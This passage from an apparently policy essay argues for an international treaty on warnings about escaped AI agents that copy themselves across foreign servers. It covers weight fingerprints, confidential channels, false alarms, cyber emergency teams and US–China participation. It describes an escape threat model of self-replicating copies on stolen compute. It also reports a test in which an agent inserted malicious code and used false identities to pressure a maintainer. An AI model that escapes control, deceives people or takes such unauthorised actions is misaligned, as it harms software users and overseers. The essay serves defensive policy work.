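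The three governments would have reason to consult on timing, because if the two copies were in contact, cutting off one might prompt the other to move. Salmon do not pose this problem. The governments could agree to act at the same minute, but Brazil should not wait long for Japan's answer, since the copy in São Paulo could spread in the meantime.

The response would also depend on the developer. Its engineers know which tools the agent had, and they can supply the fingerprint of the weights file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that hosts can use to search their disks for the same file. Even a small change to the file would alter the code, so a negative search would be only weak evidence that a host has no copy. Article 17 does not require this help, but a rule for AI should, and the developer's own government is best able to enforce that requirement.

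The example also shows that going through a State may not be the fastest way to deliver a warning. The company could have telephoned both hosting companies at 14:00 and probably should have. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings in July without waiting for diplomats. Governments help most when a host does not answer or demands a legal order, or when the copy is on a hacked hospital computer whose owner has never heard of the developer. The company and the State can send their warnings at the same time.

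### Secrets, blame and false alarms

A warning may give attackers useful information. A thief who read the notice to Brazil and Japan would learn that a valuable model is on two particular servers and could try to download the weights. A forged notice could also trick a host into cutting off an innocent customer.

Confidential channels deal with much of this. In a November paper described by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that developers confidentially notify a regulator before releasing models with serious cyber capabilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require its agency to protect commercial and State secrets. Governments could likewise send addresses only to the host States, publish a bare notice later, and exchange security codes in advance so that recipients can verify the sender. Some leaks would still happen, but having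 too many officials know about a copy is probably less dangerous than having nobody know about it.

The objection that States and companies will stay silent to avoid blame is harder to answer. South Africa's experience with Omicron gives them a reason to, and so does a recent case in the AI industry. In June, after concern about a reported way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, the American government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them, according to Biometric Update. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. That case did not involve an escape, but it may well make developers reluctant to report one.

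Gomez and colleagues point to aviation, where international rules keep accident investigation separate from blame and liability. A treaty could copy this by barring the use of a prompt warning as evidence against the State that sent it. The draft treaty also protects whistleblowers, so an employee could report what their company had hidden. These measures wouldn't persuade a government that valued secrecy above everything else to give notice, but they might persuade an undecided one, especially if it expected the victim to find out anyway.

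If the trigger were too broad, false alarms could swamp recipients. If only one in a million of the past agent runs that OpenAI reviewed had triggered a report, every billion runs would have produced 1,000 reports. In July tests by the AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review cautions that this figure is no guide to ordinary products because the testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Investigators found no harm.

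The Eurasia Review article recommends that organisations and countries share near misses like these in a common format. Gomez and colleagues also value near misses but warn that too broad a definition can overwhelm the people who must respond. The best compromise seems to be to put near misses in a shared database that staff read in office hours, and to reserve calls at any hour for break-ins abroad and uncontrolled copies. No developer has publicly reported an uncontrolled copy, so calls about copies should be rare, at least at first.

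### Whether existing cyber channels would do

Many countries already have computer emergency teams that exchange technical warnings, often at any hour, so a government might reasonably ask why AI needs its own treaty. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that these networks work well on technical matters. They cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. In their view, coordination was effective even though the networks' procedures are designed for attacks and this incident had no attacker.

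The objection is right that the emergency teams would be better recipients than a new AI office with no night staff, because they know the hosting companies and have practice in reading network addresses. But the existence of these teams does not oblige anybody to warn them. Gomez and colleagues find that existing cyber rules cover AI incidents only incidentally, usually when an incident causes a disruption that somebody notices. A short agreement could require States to send warnings about AI through the existing teams, which would be cheaper and probably quicker than building a separate system.

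### Copies that spread faster than governments talk

If each copy makes another every 12 hours, one copy becomes eight after 36 hours, about as long as OpenAI's email sat in the Australian inbox. After five days, the European code's deadline for reporting lost weights, there are 1,024. The cost of renting computers would slow this growth. At an assumed $10 an hour per copy, 1,024 copies would cost more than $10,000 an hour, which few agents could pay, though an agent that stole computing time would not have that limit.

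Gomez and colleagues share the concern. Cross-border coordination takes hours or days, so containing something that spreads faster depends on measures that people have set up beforehand. They compare such measures to the automatic trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices move too far.

For AI copies, the equivalent could be standing permission for hosts to cut off a server as soon as they receive a verified warning, with a right to compensation if the warning turns out to be wrong. Diplomats would discuss the case after the server was disconnected. This would work against slow or clumsy copying, which is the most plausible kind given the test results so far. No notification rule would be enough against a system that could double every few minutes on stolen computers, and the only real protection would be to stop the weights from leaving.

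### A treaty without the United States or China

Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and the American government has been reluctant to accept binding rules on AI. If neither country joined, a treaty would miss most of the first reports. The Cartagena Protocol already has this weakness with modified crops.

The United States and China have at least discussed warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a proposal to do so was part of the talks before the September summit (TechSpot, *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, 2026). The title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) suggests that the resulting channel will need regular use. Officials who have never used it for small matters may hesitate to use it in a crisis.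 The United States also joined the nuclear notification convention, so it does not object to every duty to warn.

A warning system can be useful with fewer members than a ban. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to dangerous AI development must extend to all countries, because any country that continues will catch up. They estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By contrast, if Japan warns Singapore about a copy, Singapore can shut it down whether or not the United States has joined the system.

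An agreement between the European Union, Brazil, Japan and other willing States could also require members to pass on what American companies tell them. The AI Office, for example, would have to tell Brazil about a copy that the Californian company had reported under the European code. The agreement would need a confidentiality arrangement to satisfy European law. The company would take on no new duty, and the United States would not have to join. States could propose the agreement at the UN General Assembly's informal meeting on AI on 15 December, which Biometric Update describes as preparation for a wider dialogue in May 2027.
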